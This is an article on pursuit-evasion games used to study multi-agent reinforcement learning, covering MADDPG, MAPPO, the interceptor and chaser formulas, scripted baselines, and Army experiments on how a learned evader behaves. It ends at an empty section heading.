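# Pursuit-evasion games as testbeds for multi-agent reinforcement learning and target acquisition

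## Pursuit games and how agents learn to play them

In a pursuit-evasion game, some agents try to catch others, which try to escape. Mathematicians have studied these games since the early 1950s, when missile guidance was one of the first applications they had in mind. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began using them to test whether several programs can act as a team. Many researchers now train the players with reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent improves through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When several agents learn at once in a shared environment, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The US Army Research Laboratory is among the groups that train pursuers and evaders this way, partly to find out how coordination arises and partly because its researchers regard the chase as a simplified military problem.

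### Three pursuers against one faster evader

Most of the experiments in the following sections use a game in which three pursuers chase a single, faster evader around an empty, bounded square. Papers often call the pursuers predators and the evader prey. Lowe, Wu and colleagues published a version with obstacles in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), and Army researchers later removed the obstacles. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues present the empty version in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022) as a simple form of target acquisition, the military task of searching for, detecting, locating and identifying a target well enough to act on it.

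The state of the game is the position and velocity of every agent, which makes four numbers per agent and sixteen in all. Coordinates run from −1 to +1 in each direction. At every time step each agent chooses an acceleration, all at once, and the simulator works out the new velocities and positions. The rest of the rules are easiest to read off the program. These are the settings in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, a widely available copy of the 2017 game, with the obstacles left out:

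| | Each pursuer | Evader |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Acceleration | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Top speed | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Observes | own position and velocity, relative positions of the other three agents, evader's velocity | own position and velocity, relative positions of the three pursuers |
| Reward for a contact | +10 to all three pursuers | −10 |
| Penalty near the edge | none | starts at 0.9 from the centre, reaches 1 at the edge, rises to at most 10 beyond it |

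A pursuer makes contact with the evader whenever their centres come within 0.125 of each other, the sum of their radii. All three pursuers then receive the same reward, even one on the far side of the square, so the reward doesn't indicate which pursuers contributed to the catch. If two pursuers touch the evader in the same step, each of the three receives 20.

The evader stays in play after a contact, and a pursuer that keeps touching it scores again at the next step. The score of an episode is therefore the number of contacts, not the time until capture. (The Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, the manual for the current release, lists an optional setting that stops the episode once pursuers are touching every evader.) The evader can also cross the boundary in this code, although the Army papers describe their plane simply as bounded. It receives a penalty at every step for each coordinate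 that is too far out, but the penalty just outside the line is about 1 point, compared with 10 for a contact, so a cornered evader does better to leave.

Training episodes last 25 time steps. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of four agents for 100,000 episodes, then tested it in episodes of 1,000 steps.

The evader's advantage in speed and acceleration is the most important setting in the game, and the sources disagree slightly about it. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, an Army paper by Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), gives the evader 33% more acceleration and 25% more top speed than a pursuer. The code agrees on acceleration (4.0 against 3.0) but makes the evader's top speed 30% higher than a pursuer's, the same figure Lowe and colleagues give for the easier of their two versions. Barton and colleagues do not explain the difference,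 and their laboratory may have run a modified copy. Five percentage points probably matter little to the conclusions, but larger changes do matter. When Lowe and colleagues made the evader twice as fast as the pursuers instead of 30% faster, contacts fell from 11.0 per episode to 0.2, with both sides trained by the same algorithm and three obstacles on the plane.

The handicap is meant to make a lone pursuer nearly useless. An evader with higher acceleration and top speed can outrun any single pursuer, so the pursuers have a reason to work together. Designers still use it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), a robotics paper, pits two learning pursuers against three evaders and gives the evaders the higher acceleration and top speed for the same reason.

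### Where the game came from

The mathematical theory began with Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. He wrote a first report on games of pursuit in 1951, worked out the general definition in the memorandum *Differential Games II* (1954), and published a book on the subject in 1965. In a differential game, the players act continuously, and differential equations determine how the state changes in response to their actions.

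Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur. A driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an unlimited open space. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the pedestrian is slow and can change direction instantly. If the car's speed and its smallest turning radius both count as 1, its motion is

x′ = sin θ, y′ = cos θ, θ′ = u, with u between −1 and +1,

where θ is the car's heading, measured from the y-axis, and u is the steering, the only thing the driver controls. The pedestrian has a speed below 1 and chooses a heading freely at each instant. Isaacs wanted to know when the driver can force a hit, when the pedestrian can dodge for ever, and how each should move. The story was partly a cover. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, a survey from the US Air Force's research establishments, remark that the problem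 stood in for military applications that would have been harder to publish.

Computer scientists adopted a quite different version of the game. Asher, Zaroukian and Barton (2018), in *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios*, trace it to a 1985 technical report by Miroslav Benda and colleagues. Four predators and one prey occupied squares of a bounded grid. At each time step, each could move one square up, down, left or right if that square was free. The prey moved at random, and the predators won by occupying all four squares next to it. They had to work together because three predators could not fill all four squares. Benda's group wanted to know how the degree of cooperation and control among the predators affected the speed of capture.

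Continuous space removes that guarantee. A single touch counts as a catch, so teamwork is useful but not logically necessary, and experimenters have to measure whether it occurred. The best-known continuous game dates from 2017, when OpenAI released a set of small two-dimensional worlds together with the learning algorithm that Lowe and colleagues had designed for them. Agents in OpenAI's original choose from a continuous range of actions by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the documentation of the maintained version. The maintained version defaults to five discrete actions: moving in one of four directions or standing still. The larger change since 1985 is that the evader also learns.

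### The value of a game, and why it is hard to compute

Isaacs's theory supplies the standard against which one would ideally judge a learned pursuer. Suppose the pursuer follows some strategy σ, the evader follows some strategy τ, and T(σ, τ) is the time until capture. The pursuer wants T small and the evader wants it large, and whatever one gains the other loses, which is what makes the game zero-sum. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies σ* and τ* such that, for every alternative σ and τ,

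T(σ*, τ) ≤ T(σ*, τ*) ≤ T(σ, τ*).

The left-hand inequality means that the evader cannot prolong the chase by abandoning τ*, and the right-hand one means that the pursuer cannot shorten it by abandoning σ*. The middle term is the value of the game. If the value is 12 seconds, a pursuer that follows σ* will catch any evader within 12 seconds, including one it has never met. Weintraub and colleagues treat this guarantee as central to the field. However, σ* may not be the fastest strategy against a particular evader. It might need 10 seconds to catch a clumsy evader that a strategy built around that evader's mistakes would catch in 7.

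The same definitions apply to the three-against-one game if one treats the pursuers as a single player and replaces capture time with the expected number of contacts, which the pursuers now try to raise. The match is imperfect because the penalty at the edge takes points from the evader without giving them to any pursuer.

For simple games one can find the value by solving an equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Write V(s) for the value when play starts from state s. If both sides play optimally, each second of play must use up exactly one second of the time remaining, so V must fall at a rate of 1 along the path they take:

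min over u, max over w, of ∇V(s) · f(s, u, w) = −1,

where u and w are the pursuer's and evader's controls, f gives the resulting motion, and V is zero wherever the pursuer has already made the catch. The usual numerical method stores V on a grid of states, and here extra players become expensive. The chauffeur game has five state variables, but only the pedestrian's position relative to the car matters, which leaves two. At 100 grid points per variable that is 10,000 cells. The three-against-one game has sixteen variables, and because the edges of the square stay put, nobody can reduce them by considering relative positions alone. The same resolution would take 10³² cells. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games*, a robotics paper of 2017, dismisses the equation as a practical method for general games on these grounds, the "curse of dimensionality" to which *Autonomous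 Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) refers.

Besides their size, pursuit-evasion games are hard to solve because their solutions contain surfaces in the state space where the best action switches abruptly or the value jumps. Someone has to find these surfaces and fit together the pieces of the solution that they separate. According to *Operator-Theoretic Methods for Differential Games* (2025), the full solution of the homicidal chauffeur took 17 years, and there is still no general way to automate this work for games with such singularities. Weintraub and colleagues cite an analysis in which adding a second pursuer created a new singular region, where the two pursuers can guarantee equal miss distances whatever the evader does. With more than two pursuers, the solution must also assign each one a role.

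### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning gives up the guarantee and looks for a strategy that does well in practice. The agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, usually in the form of a neural network. It plays many episodes, and the training program adjusts the network so as to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

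Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a contact 25 steps away counts for a little over a quarter of an immediate one.

Adjusting the policy requires some estimate of which actions were good. An actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to provide this estimate for the policy, which is called the actor. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the single-agent method on which the 2017 algorithm builds, differentiates the critic to compute how its estimate would change if the acceleration were slightly different. It then shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the estimate. To reuse experience, DDPG keeps past steps in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

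All of this assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. Weintraub and colleagues observe that a differential game becomes an ordinary one-sided control problem once every player's strategy but one is fixed. Similarly, if two pursuers and the evader follow fixed policies, the third pursuer can treat them as part of the environment. In MARL, however, all the agents' policies keep changing. Suppose that early in training the evader always breaks left when a pursuer approaches from the right, and the pursuer learns to cut across. Thousands of episodes later, the evader has learned to break right instead. The same observation and action now lead to a different outcome, and nothing in the pursuer's own data explains why. This is called non-stationarity. It also makes the replay buffer unreliable, because opponents and teammates no longer behave as they did when the data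 was recorded.

Other agents also add noise. Lowe and colleagues analyze a toy case in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and all receive a reward only if every one of them chose 1. A single trial yields an update in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is one in sixteen for four agents and about one in a thousand for ten. In every other trial the reward is zero and the agents learn nothing. Fernandez, Asher and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty as variance that grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the toy case, however, the variance shrinks, as Lowe and colleagues point out, but the useful signal shrinks faster.

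### MADDPG, step by step

Lowe and colleagues proposed multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), in which a critic receives every agent's action as input. Given the current state and all the actions, the next state of the game does not depend on the policies that produced those actions. The dynamics the critic learns from therefore stay fixed, however much the other agents change.

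Each of the four agents has an actor and a critic of its own. The actor μᵢ takes only that agent's observation oᵢ. The critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) takes x, the observations of all four agents joined together, and all four actions. With the observations in the table above, a pursuer's actor works from 12 numbers and the evader's from 10, while every critic works from 46 plus the actions. Training then repeats this cycle:

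1. Every agent observes and acts, with some random noise added so that it tries new things: aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ) + noise.
2. The program stores the observations, the four actions, the four rewards and the resulting observations x′ in a buffer that holds a million records.
3. After every 100 new records, it draws a random batch. For each agent i it computes a target, y = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, a′₂, a′₃, a′₄), the reward received plus the discounted estimate of what comes next, where each a′ is the action that agent's policy would choose in the new situation.
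4. It adjusts critic i to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ − y)².
5. It adjusts actor i along ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ, where the second gradient is taken with respect to agent i's own action while the other three actions stay as recorded. In words: given what the others did, which change in this agent's acceleration would have raised its expected return?
6. The networks marked with a prime in step 3 are slow-moving copies. The program moves each copy 1% of the way towards the current network, which keeps the target from shifting under the critic at every update.

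After training, the program discards the critics, and each actor plays using only its own observations. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. It suits machines that developers can train together in a simulator but that must later act separately. The pursuit game hardly tests decentralised execution, because every agent observes the exact position of every other. A pursuer does not, however, observe its teammates' velocities or intentions.

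MADDPG gives each agent a separate critic, so the agents' rewards can conflict and the method can train both sides of a chase at once. However, each critic's input grows with every agent added, and Fernandez and colleagues judge that the method does not scale well beyond a dozen agents.

MADDPG also only partly solves non-stationarity. Giving the critic all the agents' actions makes the transitions predictable, but the target in step 3 still depends on the other agents' policies, so the quantity the critic estimates shifts as those agents learn. Nothing in the cycle steers the two sides to an equilibrium either. When players move simultaneously, an equilibrium may require each of them to choose partly at random, but MADDPG's actors are deterministic once the exploration noise is off. Lowe and colleagues warn that an agent in a competitive game can overfit to its particular opponents and fail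 when they change. As a remedy, they tried training against several versions of each opponent.

How much does the extra information in the critic help pursuers? Lowe and colleagues matched sides trained by MADDPG against sides trained by plain DDPG and counted contacts per episode:

| Evader they face | Pursuers trained by DDPG | Pursuers trained by MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG evader, 30% faster | 9.4 | 16.1 |
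| MADDPG evader, 30% faster | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| DDPG evader, 100% faster | 0.321 | 0.405 |
| MADDPG evader, 100% faster | 0.298 | 0.202 |

The paper's text stresses the contrast between 16.1 and 10.3, but those results differ in both the pursuers' and the evader's training algorithms. The results are more mixed when the evader is the same. Against a DDPG evader, pursuers gain a lot from MADDPG (9.4 to 16.1). Against a MADDPG evader, they gain little at the lower speed (10.3 to 11.0) and do worse at the higher speed. These are averages over three training runs, so the small gaps may be noise. The table gives decent evidence that MADDPG trains better players overall, but much weaker evidence that it makes pursuers act as a team.

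### MAPPO, the common replacement

The Army papers kept using MADDPG, but the wider field now largely uses other methods. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG as "no longer widely used", but notes that other methods have adopted its centralised critic extensively. MAPPO, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is now a common choice. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on four sets of games.

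MAPPO keeps centralised training and decentralised execution but changes most of the rest. Its critic estimates the value of the overall state, V(s), without taking the agents' actions as input. The policy outputs probabilities over actions, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than V(s) had predicted, within a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. MAPPO has no replay buffer, so each update uses recent play by the current policies, which avoids training on outdated records of the other agents' behaviour. Identical agents, such as the three pursuers, can share a single network.

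On three cooperative tasks from the same particle worlds, MAPPO matched or beat MADDPG with a comparable amount of experience. A version whose critic received only the agent's own observation mostly did so too, which suggests that the centralised critic matters less in these small worlds than the 2017 argument implies. However, none of the three tasks was a chase, and Yu and colleagues studied only games in which all agents share one reward. Using MAPPO with pursuers and evaders requires giving the opposing sides separate critics, as *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) does for its competitive and mixed games.

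## Chaser, interceptor and other scripted strategies

A learned pursuer's score means little on its own, so researchers also run the game with pursuers that don't learn but follow a fixed formula, called a scripted strategy (or "analytical strategy" in the Army papers). Sharma and colleagues use two. Their chaser always heads for the evader's current position at full speed and acceleration. Their interceptor heads for the closest point at which it could meet the evader if the evader kept its current speed and heading. The chaser roughly resembles predators that gradually close in on their prey, and the interceptor roughly resembles ambush predators that strike before the prey can change course. Neither responds to the other pursuers' actions.

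### Where the interceptor aims

Let r be the evader's position relative to the pursuer, v the evader's velocity and s the pursuer's speed. After time t the evader will be at r + vt, and a pursuer running in a straight line will have covered a distance st. The two can meet when

|r + vt| = st.

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in t:

(s² − |v|²)t² − 2(r · v)t − |r|² = 0.

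If the pursuer is faster than the evader, this has exactly one positive solution:

t = [r · v + √((r · v)² + (s² − |v|²)|r|²)] / (s² − |v|²).

The interceptor heads for the point r + vt. No other route is quicker, because at every earlier moment the evader is farther away than the interceptor could have travelled.

Suppose the evader is 10 units away and moves at speed 3, at right angles to the line between the two agents, while the interceptor's speed is 5. Then r · v is zero and t = 10/√(25 − 9) = 2.5. In that time the evader covers 7.5 units, and the interceptor runs 12.5 units in a straight line to meet it.

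The chaser starts by running towards a place that the evader is already leaving. It has to keep turning, and it finishes almost directly behind the evader. One can still find its time exactly. Let ψ be the angle between the evader's heading and the line from pursuer to evader. The distance |r| shrinks at the rate s − |v| cos ψ, while r · v changes at the rate |v|² − s|v| cos ψ. In the sum s|r| + r · v the cosine terms cancel, so the sum falls at the constant rate s² − |v|² until it reaches zero at the catch. The chaser therefore needs

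T = (s|r| + r · v) / (s² − |v|²),

which in the example is 50/16 = 3.125 time units, a quarter longer than the interceptor. The two formulas differ only in that the chaser's has s|r| where the interceptor's has the square root. The root is never larger than s|r|, and the two are equal only when the evader runs straight towards the pursuer or straight away from it. Against an evader that holds its course, then, interception is never slower than chasing.

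These times are idealised because they treat the agents as points and assume that a pursuer can change direction instantly. In the game, contact occurs when the centres are still 0.125 apart, and an agent controls its acceleration, not its velocity. Barton and colleagues' chasers accelerate as hard as they can toward the evader, but a chaser already moving sideways keeps some of that motion and can swing past.

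The interceptor can also find the interception point geometrically. The points that both agents could reach at the same moment form the Apollonius circle, and the interception point is where the evader's path crosses it. *Virtual Target Selection for a Multiple-Pursuer Multiple-Evader Scenario* (2023) uses this construction. With Weintraub and colleagues' formulas for a faster pursuer, the circle in the example has a radius of 9.375 units and a centre 5.625 units beyond the evader. Because the circle surrounds the evader, any straight path the evader takes must cross it.

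*One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) gives a pursuer strategy that guarantees capture as close as one likes to this circle, as drawn at the start, whatever a slower evader does. The chaser strategy has no such guarantee, and in the example it catches the evader outside the circle. That could matter if the evader were trying to reach a goal as well as avoid capture. The proof does not cover agents with inertia, a capture radius above zero, or obstacles, and the Army's game has the first two.

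### When the evader is faster

The game gives the evader the higher top speed, and this changes the interceptor's problem completely. To meet the evader on a straight course, a pursuer has to match the part of the evader's velocity that runs across the line between them. If φ is the angle between the evader's heading and the direct line from evader to pursuer, that part is |v| sin φ. A slower pursuer therefore has an interception point only if the evader is approaching and

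sin φ ≤ s/|v|.

Ghose, Horiuchi and colleagues (2006), in *Echolocating Bats Use a Nearly Time-Optimal Strategy to Intercept Prey*, state the same speed requirement for a bat chasing an insect. When the pursuer exceeds this requirement, the quadratic has two positive solutions, because the pursuer could meet the evader as it approaches or farther along its path. The interceptor chooses the earlier meeting point, which is also the closer one.

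If the pursuer has 0.8 of the evader's speed, as in the Army's version of the game, the limit is about 53 degrees on either side of the direct line. In *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020) obtain this limit from the tangents to the Apollonius circle, which now surrounds the pursuer instead of the evader, and then ask how many pursuers it takes to cover every direction in which the evader might run. The table applies their formula to the three speed settings from the previous section: 25% in the Army's description, 30% in the published code, and 100% in the harder version from 2017.

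| Evader's speed advantage | Largest angle φ with an interception point | Share of all headings | Pursuers needed to cover every heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53° | 30% | 4 |
| 30% | 50° | 28% | 4 |
| 100% | 30° | 17% | 6 |

Three pursuers are therefore one too few to cover every heading on an open plane. In the Army's version, even perfectly spaced pursuers leave about 41 degrees around the evader uncovered, so they must rely on the edges of the square to limit its escape. Covering every heading would not guarantee a catch, since the evader can turn as a pursuer closes in. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that a faster evader can escape any number of slower pursuers if capture means reaching exactly the same point, so the pursuers have a chance only because they can make contact from a distance.

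If the evader runs at top speed and all headings are equally likely, a single interceptor has no point to aim for about 70% of the time. An evader trained to avoid contact will probably head away from pursuers more often than this assumes. The equation always has a solution while the evader is moving more slowly than the pursuer, for instance in the middle of a sharp turn, but this is temporary. Sharma and colleagues do not say what their interceptor does when there is no solution, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess. It might head for the evader's present position, which would make it a chaser for much of the game, or for the point where the two would pass closest, or it might keep its last heading.

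### When the evader turns

Even where a solution exists, it depends on a prediction that the evader can make wrong at any time by changing course. In the example with the faster pursuer, if the evader reverses direction after 1 time unit, the predicted meeting point moves from 7.5 units up the evader's path to 1.5 units on the other side of its starting point. That is a shift of 9 units, although the evader has hardly moved. An interceptor that kept to its first plan would arrive 9 units from the evader.

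An interceptor that recalculated at once and could turn instantly would still make contact after 2.5 time units. But a pursuer with inertia first has to cancel its sideways speed of 3 and build up the same speed in the opposite direction. In the Army's game, the evader has a third more acceleration than any pursuer, so it can reverse sooner than a pursuer can follow. The chaser is less exposed to such feints because it aims at the evader's position, which cannot change suddenly. The edge of the square causes a similar error because the formula does not account for it. The predicted point may therefore lie outside the square, where the evader has good reason not to go.

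Engineers and biologists have studied related rules for much longer than the Army's game has existed. They call the chaser's rule pure pursuit. When the interceptor pursues a steady evader, the line between them keeps pointing the same way as it shortens, which sailors have long used as a sign of a collision course. In the example, both have moved 3 units sideways after 1 time unit, so the line is shorter but its direction is unchanged. A pursuer can therefore aim for a collision without calculating a meeting point, by steering so that this line does not rotate.

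This rule is usually called constant bearing or parallel navigation, but sources define "constant bearing" differently. Ghose and colleagues and Vos (2024), in the Delft University of Technology thesis *Hunt like a Dragonfly and Strike like a Drone*, use it for a fixed angle between the pursuer's heading and the evader. They use "constant absolute target direction" when the line from pursuer to evader keeps a fixed direction in space. *Reversals in Movement Direction in Locomotor Interception of Uniformly Moving Targets* reserves "constant bearing" for this second case. The distinction disappears when the evader runs straight at a constant speed, but it matters when the evader dodges. Ghose and colleagues analysed 30 successful captures by eight bats and found that, at least in the horizontal plane, the bats kept the direction of the line nearly constant while their own heading kept changing.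 They argue that this gives the quickest interception for each short stretch of an erratic path, though no strategy can guarantee the quickest interception overall when the target's future motion is unknown.

Proportional navigation implements the idea with a simple feedback rule in which the pursuer's turn rate is proportional to the rotation rate of the line to the target. It needs no estimate of the target's size or distance. Most modern missiles use some form of it, according to *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, which finds the same rule in flies. Proportional navigation reacts to the error as it appears, whereas the Army's interceptor computes a destination from the evader's exact velocity.

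None of these rules is best against every evader. *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (Chance, 2019) reports conditions in which parallel navigation is not the best choice, such as when the prey can manoeuvre quickly, and proposes strategies that mix it with pure pursuit. So interceptors may not beat chasers against a learning evader, even though they do against one that runs straight.

### What scripted baselines are for

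Experimenters use scripted strategies for three different jobs, and a script that suits one may be useless for another.

A scripted strategy is a good performance baseline only if it has the same speed, acceleration and information as the learned agent and its designer has tuned it with comparable care. Otherwise, a large gap between the two may have little to do with learning. Vos trained a simulated quadcopter to catch moths and tested it on recordings of real moth flights. The learned pursuer caught 92% of them, against 19% for a version of proportional navigation. But Vos had tuned that version by hand and had not designed it for the quadcopter, and its commands ignored the vehicle's current state. Vos attributes the gap to the learned pursuer's better control of the quadcopter. Two other results in the thesis support this explanation. A pursuer trained only against targets flying in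 straight lines caught 42%, more than twice as many as proportional navigation, and the most successful learned pursuers mostly flew pure pursuit, the simplest rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce skilled control of a quadcopter, but almost no evidence that it found a better pursuit strategy.

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They gave their learned controller and two classical ones the same camera-based estimates of the target, and tuned the classical controllers by testing a range of settings. The learned controller still performed best under most simulated conditions. In other drone studies, scripted pursuers come closer to matching learned ones. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares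 learned pursuers with pure pursuit and a form of proportional navigation, and in *AgilePE* (2026) learned pursuers were competitive with scripted ones but not clearly better.

Scripted strategies sometimes beat learned ones. *Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) simulates predators and prey on a plane without edges, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The paper used PPO to train six prey for 4,000 episodes of 3,000 steps to avoid one scripted predator, which swam straight for its prey. It then compared the trained prey over 200 test episodes with two scripts: random movement and TurnAway, which makes a prey turn its back on the predator and swim away.

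Prey trained individually suffered about five captures per episode on average, compared with fewer than one for prey that followed TurnAway. When all six prey shared a single network and learned from one another's experience, they did better than the individually trained prey but still worse than those following TurnAway. Under the shared policy they learned, every prey swam in the same direction all the time.

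The chaser's formula explains why TurnAway is so hard to beat here. On an open plane, the straight course that prolongs the chase most is directly away from the faster chaser. A one-line rule was therefore nearly ideal against this simple predator, but the trained prey did not learn it. Had Kölle and colleagues compared their prey only with random movement, the training would have looked successful. This does not make TurnAway a good general strategy, because in a bounded square it would drive the evader into a wall or corner, and several pursuers could exploit it by approaching from different sides.

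Scripted strategies can also serve as controlled opponents that probe a learned policy. Sharma and colleagues freeze a trained evader and replace its usual pursuers with chasers, interceptors or a mixture, so that any change in the evader's behaviour must come from the change in pursuers. A scripted opponent can be weak, as long as it behaves consistently and differs from the training opponents in a known way. The chaser suits this purpose better than the interceptor because one sentence describes it completely, whereas nobody outside the laboratory knows how the interceptor behaved when it had no interception point. If the evader moves differently against interceptors, the cause could be the interception or the undocumented fallback.

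A higher score in this kind of test does not necessarily show that a learned team coordinates, because the team could beat scripted chasers through individual skill alone, for instance if each pursuer learned to cut corners. Sharma and colleagues' scripted teams made far fewer contacts than the trained pursuers did, but the evader is so fast that a pursuer acting alone is nearly useless, and each of the three chasers acts alone. They all run at the same point and tend to end up together behind the evader. The sectors they cover, each about 106 degrees wide, then overlap and leave most directions open.

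Scripts also serve as reference points for measuring coordination, because the experimenter knows in advance how strongly the pursuers' actions depend on one another. A chaser's action depends only on its own position and the evader's, so a measure of coordination should give a team of chasers a score near zero. This is a useful test of the measure, because three chasers following the same evader will often move alike, and a crude measure would count that as teamwork.

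For the other end of the scale Barton and colleagues devised "Spring" pursuers. Each one starts from the chaser's rule and adds forces from imaginary springs that connect it to its teammates:

direction of movement = pull towards the evader + sum of the spring forces.

The springs constrain the pursuers' positions and velocities relative to one another, which makes their actions interdependent by design. If one pursuer moves off, the forces on the other two change, and so do their actions. Barton and colleagues treat Chaser and Spring as lower and upper bounds on coordinated behaviour, and their measure clearly separated the two. But Spring is only a loose upper bound. The paper describes the springs in words and gives no formula for the forces, and stiffer springs would presumably tie the pursuers together even more closely.

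Strong coordination is not necessarily useful. Springs hold a group in formation whether or not that formation blocks the evader's escape. The trained pursuers in the same experiment earned much more reward than the Spring team.

Scripted pursuers can also coordinate to capture the evader. In the encirclement rule of Fang and colleagues, each pursuer compares the gaps between itself and its two neighbours, as seen from the evader, and circles towards the wider gap while closing in. The pursuers spread out until the gaps are equal, without having to predict where the evader will go. Such a team would be a much harder baseline than three chasers, and beating it would be stronger evidence of teamwork, but neither Army experiment included one.

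### Adding learning to an interception formula

Some researchers no longer treat the formula as a rival and make it part of the learned policy. In *Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains* (2026), Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer, of Bowie State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe a pursuer that blends two directions:

u = ω · u_formula + (1 − ω) · u_learned.

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. It starts near 1, so the formula guides the pursuer while the learned part is still poor, and it falls as training proceeds. Training also becomes harder in stages, with evaders at 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.1 times the pursuer's speed. The researchers argue that the blend keeps the pursuer's behaviour interpretable, since one can split any action into its formula and learned parts. This advantage shrinks as ω falls, because more of each action comes from the network.

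In a circular arena with a radius of 10 units, the hybrid caught a single evader in 94% of 100 episodes, with a median capture time of 1.8 seconds. The formula alone caught it in 24%, with a median of 5.0 seconds. However, the comparison cannot show how much the learning contributed, because the formula-only pursuer was handicapped. It moved at 4 metres per second, and the hybrid at 10. The evaders' speeds ranged from 1 to 5 metres per second, so the hybrid was at least twice as fast as every evader, while the formula-only pursuer was slower than some of them. The formula-only pursuer also assumed that every evader moved at 2.5 metres per second, when the average was 3.23, so it would tend to aim behind its target.

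The formula Akinmolayan and colleagues use is weaker than the one derived above because it takes the pursuer's current velocity as given instead of solving for the direction it should take. It therefore gives the moment when the two agents would pass closest if neither changed course. In the worked example, a pursuer that begins by running straight at the evader would aim at a point 4.4 units up the evader's path, instead of the correct 7.5. If it recalculates as it turns, the error shrinks, but it loses time at the start. A pursuer at rest would aim at the evader's present position, as a chaser does.

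In a second experiment, four pursuers guard two stations against three evaders that also learn. The paper lists a single top speed for pursuers, 9 metres per second against the evaders' 11, so this comparison may be fairer. The hybrid team kept every evader away from the stations in 78.5% of episodes, compared with 52.3% for the formula-based team. Its median capture time was 63 steps, compared with 97. Much of the teamwork is scripted. Fixed rules determine when each pursuer guards, intercepts, returns or recharges, and pursuers broadcast the threats they detect. Learning changes how a pursuer intercepts once those rules have sent it out, and the results suggest that it improves interception. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper reports 100 test episodes, which cannot produce a success rate of 78.5%.

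## What one learned evader did against scripted pursuers

Sharma and colleagues asked whether a trained evader would behave differently against pursuers unlike those it had trained with, and they describe the result as emergent behaviour. In reinforcement learning, this usually means behaviour that training produced without anyone specifying it. The evader's reward covers only contacts and the edge of the square, so if it ends up running in circles, that behaviour counts as emergent.

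Scientists who study crowds, flocks or markets use a narrower definition of emergent behavior. In the University of Maryland thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry (2023) reserves the term for patterns that arise from interactions within a group that has no central plan. One example is how people in many cities stand on one side of an escalator and walk on the other. Nobody directs them, the habit has not formed in every city, and watching a single passenger would not reveal it. The pattern disappears when there are few passengers and turns into gridlock when there are too many. By this definition, the evader's circling must be unprogrammed and must also depend on what the other agents do. An experimenter can check for that dependence by changing the pursuers while keeping the evader the same.

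### One evader, five teams of pursuers

After training, the Army team froze the evader's policy and ran it against five pursuer teams. One was the team of three it had trained with, and the other four were the possible mixes of chasers and interceptors. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so testing took 5 million steps, twice as many as training.

| Pursuers | Contacts in 1,000 episodes | Contacts per episode | Mean radius of evader's path |
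|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chasers | 144 | 0.14 | 0.50–0.55 |
| 2 chasers, 1 interceptor | 907 | 0.91 | 0.50–0.55 |
| 1 chaser, 2 interceptors | 1,109 | 1.11 | 0.50–0.55 |
| 3 interceptors | 1,377 | 1.38 | 0.50–0.55 |
| 3 learned pursuers | 99,700 | 99.7 | 0.75–0.85 |

The learned pursuers touched the evader about once every ten steps, 72 times as often as the best scripted team. Sharma and colleagues point out that the scripted teams made more contacts each time an interceptor replaced a chaser. The first replacement made by far the largest difference. If every interceptor had added the same amount, the four totals would have been 144, 555, 966 and 1,377, and both mixed teams made more contacts than that. Chasers and interceptors ignore their teammates, so this can't be deliberate teamwork. Perhaps the chasers drive the evader along a path that an interceptor can cut off.

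The mean radius is the evader's average distance from its own average position during an episode:

mean radius = (1/n) Σ √((xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where n is the number of steps and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of its coordinates. An evader that stood still would score zero wherever it stood. One that spent equal time in every part of the square would score about 0.77, which falls within the range recorded against the learned pursuers. The radius alone is therefore weak evidence of circling in that case, although the maps of the evader's positions do show a broad loop. Against the scripted teams the evader kept to a much tighter ring, and its radius varied less from episode to episode.

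### Why a circle works against chasers

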